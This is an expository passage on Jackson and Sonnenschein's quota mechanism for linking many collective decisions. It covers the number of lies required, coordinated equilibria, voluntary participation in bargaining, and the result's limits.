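A voter may choose to lie more often than he has to. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) correct the original article on this point in their *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*. Suppose that one person faces three decisions, that his possible types A, B and C have the favourites a, b and c, and that he must report each type once. If his true types are A, A and B, he can report A, C and B, which takes only one lie but produces c in the second decision. If type A values b at 0.9 and c at 0, and type B values b at 1 and c at 0.5, he would rather report A, B and C, which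 takes two lies. Ball and colleagues prove that the number of lies is at most the minimum multiplied by one less than the number of types. The share of lies therefore still goes to zero, and the theorem holds with this looser definition of near-honesty.

### Other equilibria

Under BIC alone, voters may end up in an equilibrium nobody wants, but the quota mechanism largely avoids this problem. With two voters, each can secure close to his target payoff by being as honest as the quota allows and choosing his forced lies at random. The other voter must meet his own quota, so whatever his strategy, his reports have the expected distribution across the decisions where the first voter has a given type. Every equilibrium must therefore give both voters at least about their target payoffs, and neither can get much more because the target is efficient.

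With three or more voters, some could coordinate their reports. In an example by Jackson and Sonnenschein, a group of at least seven people considers many public projects. Each project costs 3/4, and each person values it at 1 with probability 2/3 and at 0 otherwise. Those who report 1 share the cost. In one equilibrium, everyone except person 1 claims to want the same two thirds of the projects. Person 1 must pay the full cost of any other project he wants, and the group builds only 8/9 of the projects, although almost all are worth building. To prevent such coordination, the mechanism checks whether the voters' reports look independent and replaces suspicious ones with random reports.

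The method also works when participation is voluntary. In a bargaining problem, a seller who values almost all her goods highly would lose by meeting the quota. Jackson and Sonnenschein therefore let anyone withdraw from the whole arrangement after seeing the outcome. If the target rule gives each person a strict expected gain from taking part, withdrawals become very rare as the number of decisions grows, and the outcome still approaches the target. So two traders with many independent goods can nearly overcome Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result. *A note on linked bargaining* refines the mechanism for this case so that the loss shrinks exponentially with the number of goods.

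### How this fits with the impossibility for one decision

With a single decision, a voter under an efficient rule gives way if he cares little, in return for getting his way if he cares a lot. He would accept this bargain before learning his type. Once he knows that he cares little, he has no reason to keep it, because the cases in which he would have cared a lot are only hypothetical. With many decisions, he cares a lot about some and little about others, so he can make the trade across decisions.

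The quota also draws out information about the scale of a voter's utilities, which a BIC rule for one decision cannot use. If a voter has utilities of (0.9, 0.45, 0) on one decision and (0.3, 0.15, 0) on another, he will give up influence on the second to gain influence on the first. The rule still cannot compare his stakes with those of other voters, except through the weights the designer puts into the target rule.

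The result is approximate. With any fixed number of decisions, the quota forces some lies and the group loses some efficiency, so the theorem for one decision remains true. The method also relies on the prior. If voters in the example have strong preferences on 60 per cent of decisions instead of the expected 50, they must understate their preferences on about a tenth of decisions, however long the list is. The quota also distorts the reports of a voter whose strength of preference is correlated across decisions. Someone who cares intensely about everything this year has to claim that half of it hardly matters to him.

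If the decisions come one after another, the voters also have to be patient. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the result still holds when voters discount future payoffs only slightly. A voter who cares much more about the present would use up his strong reports on the early decisions, leaving only weak ones for later.
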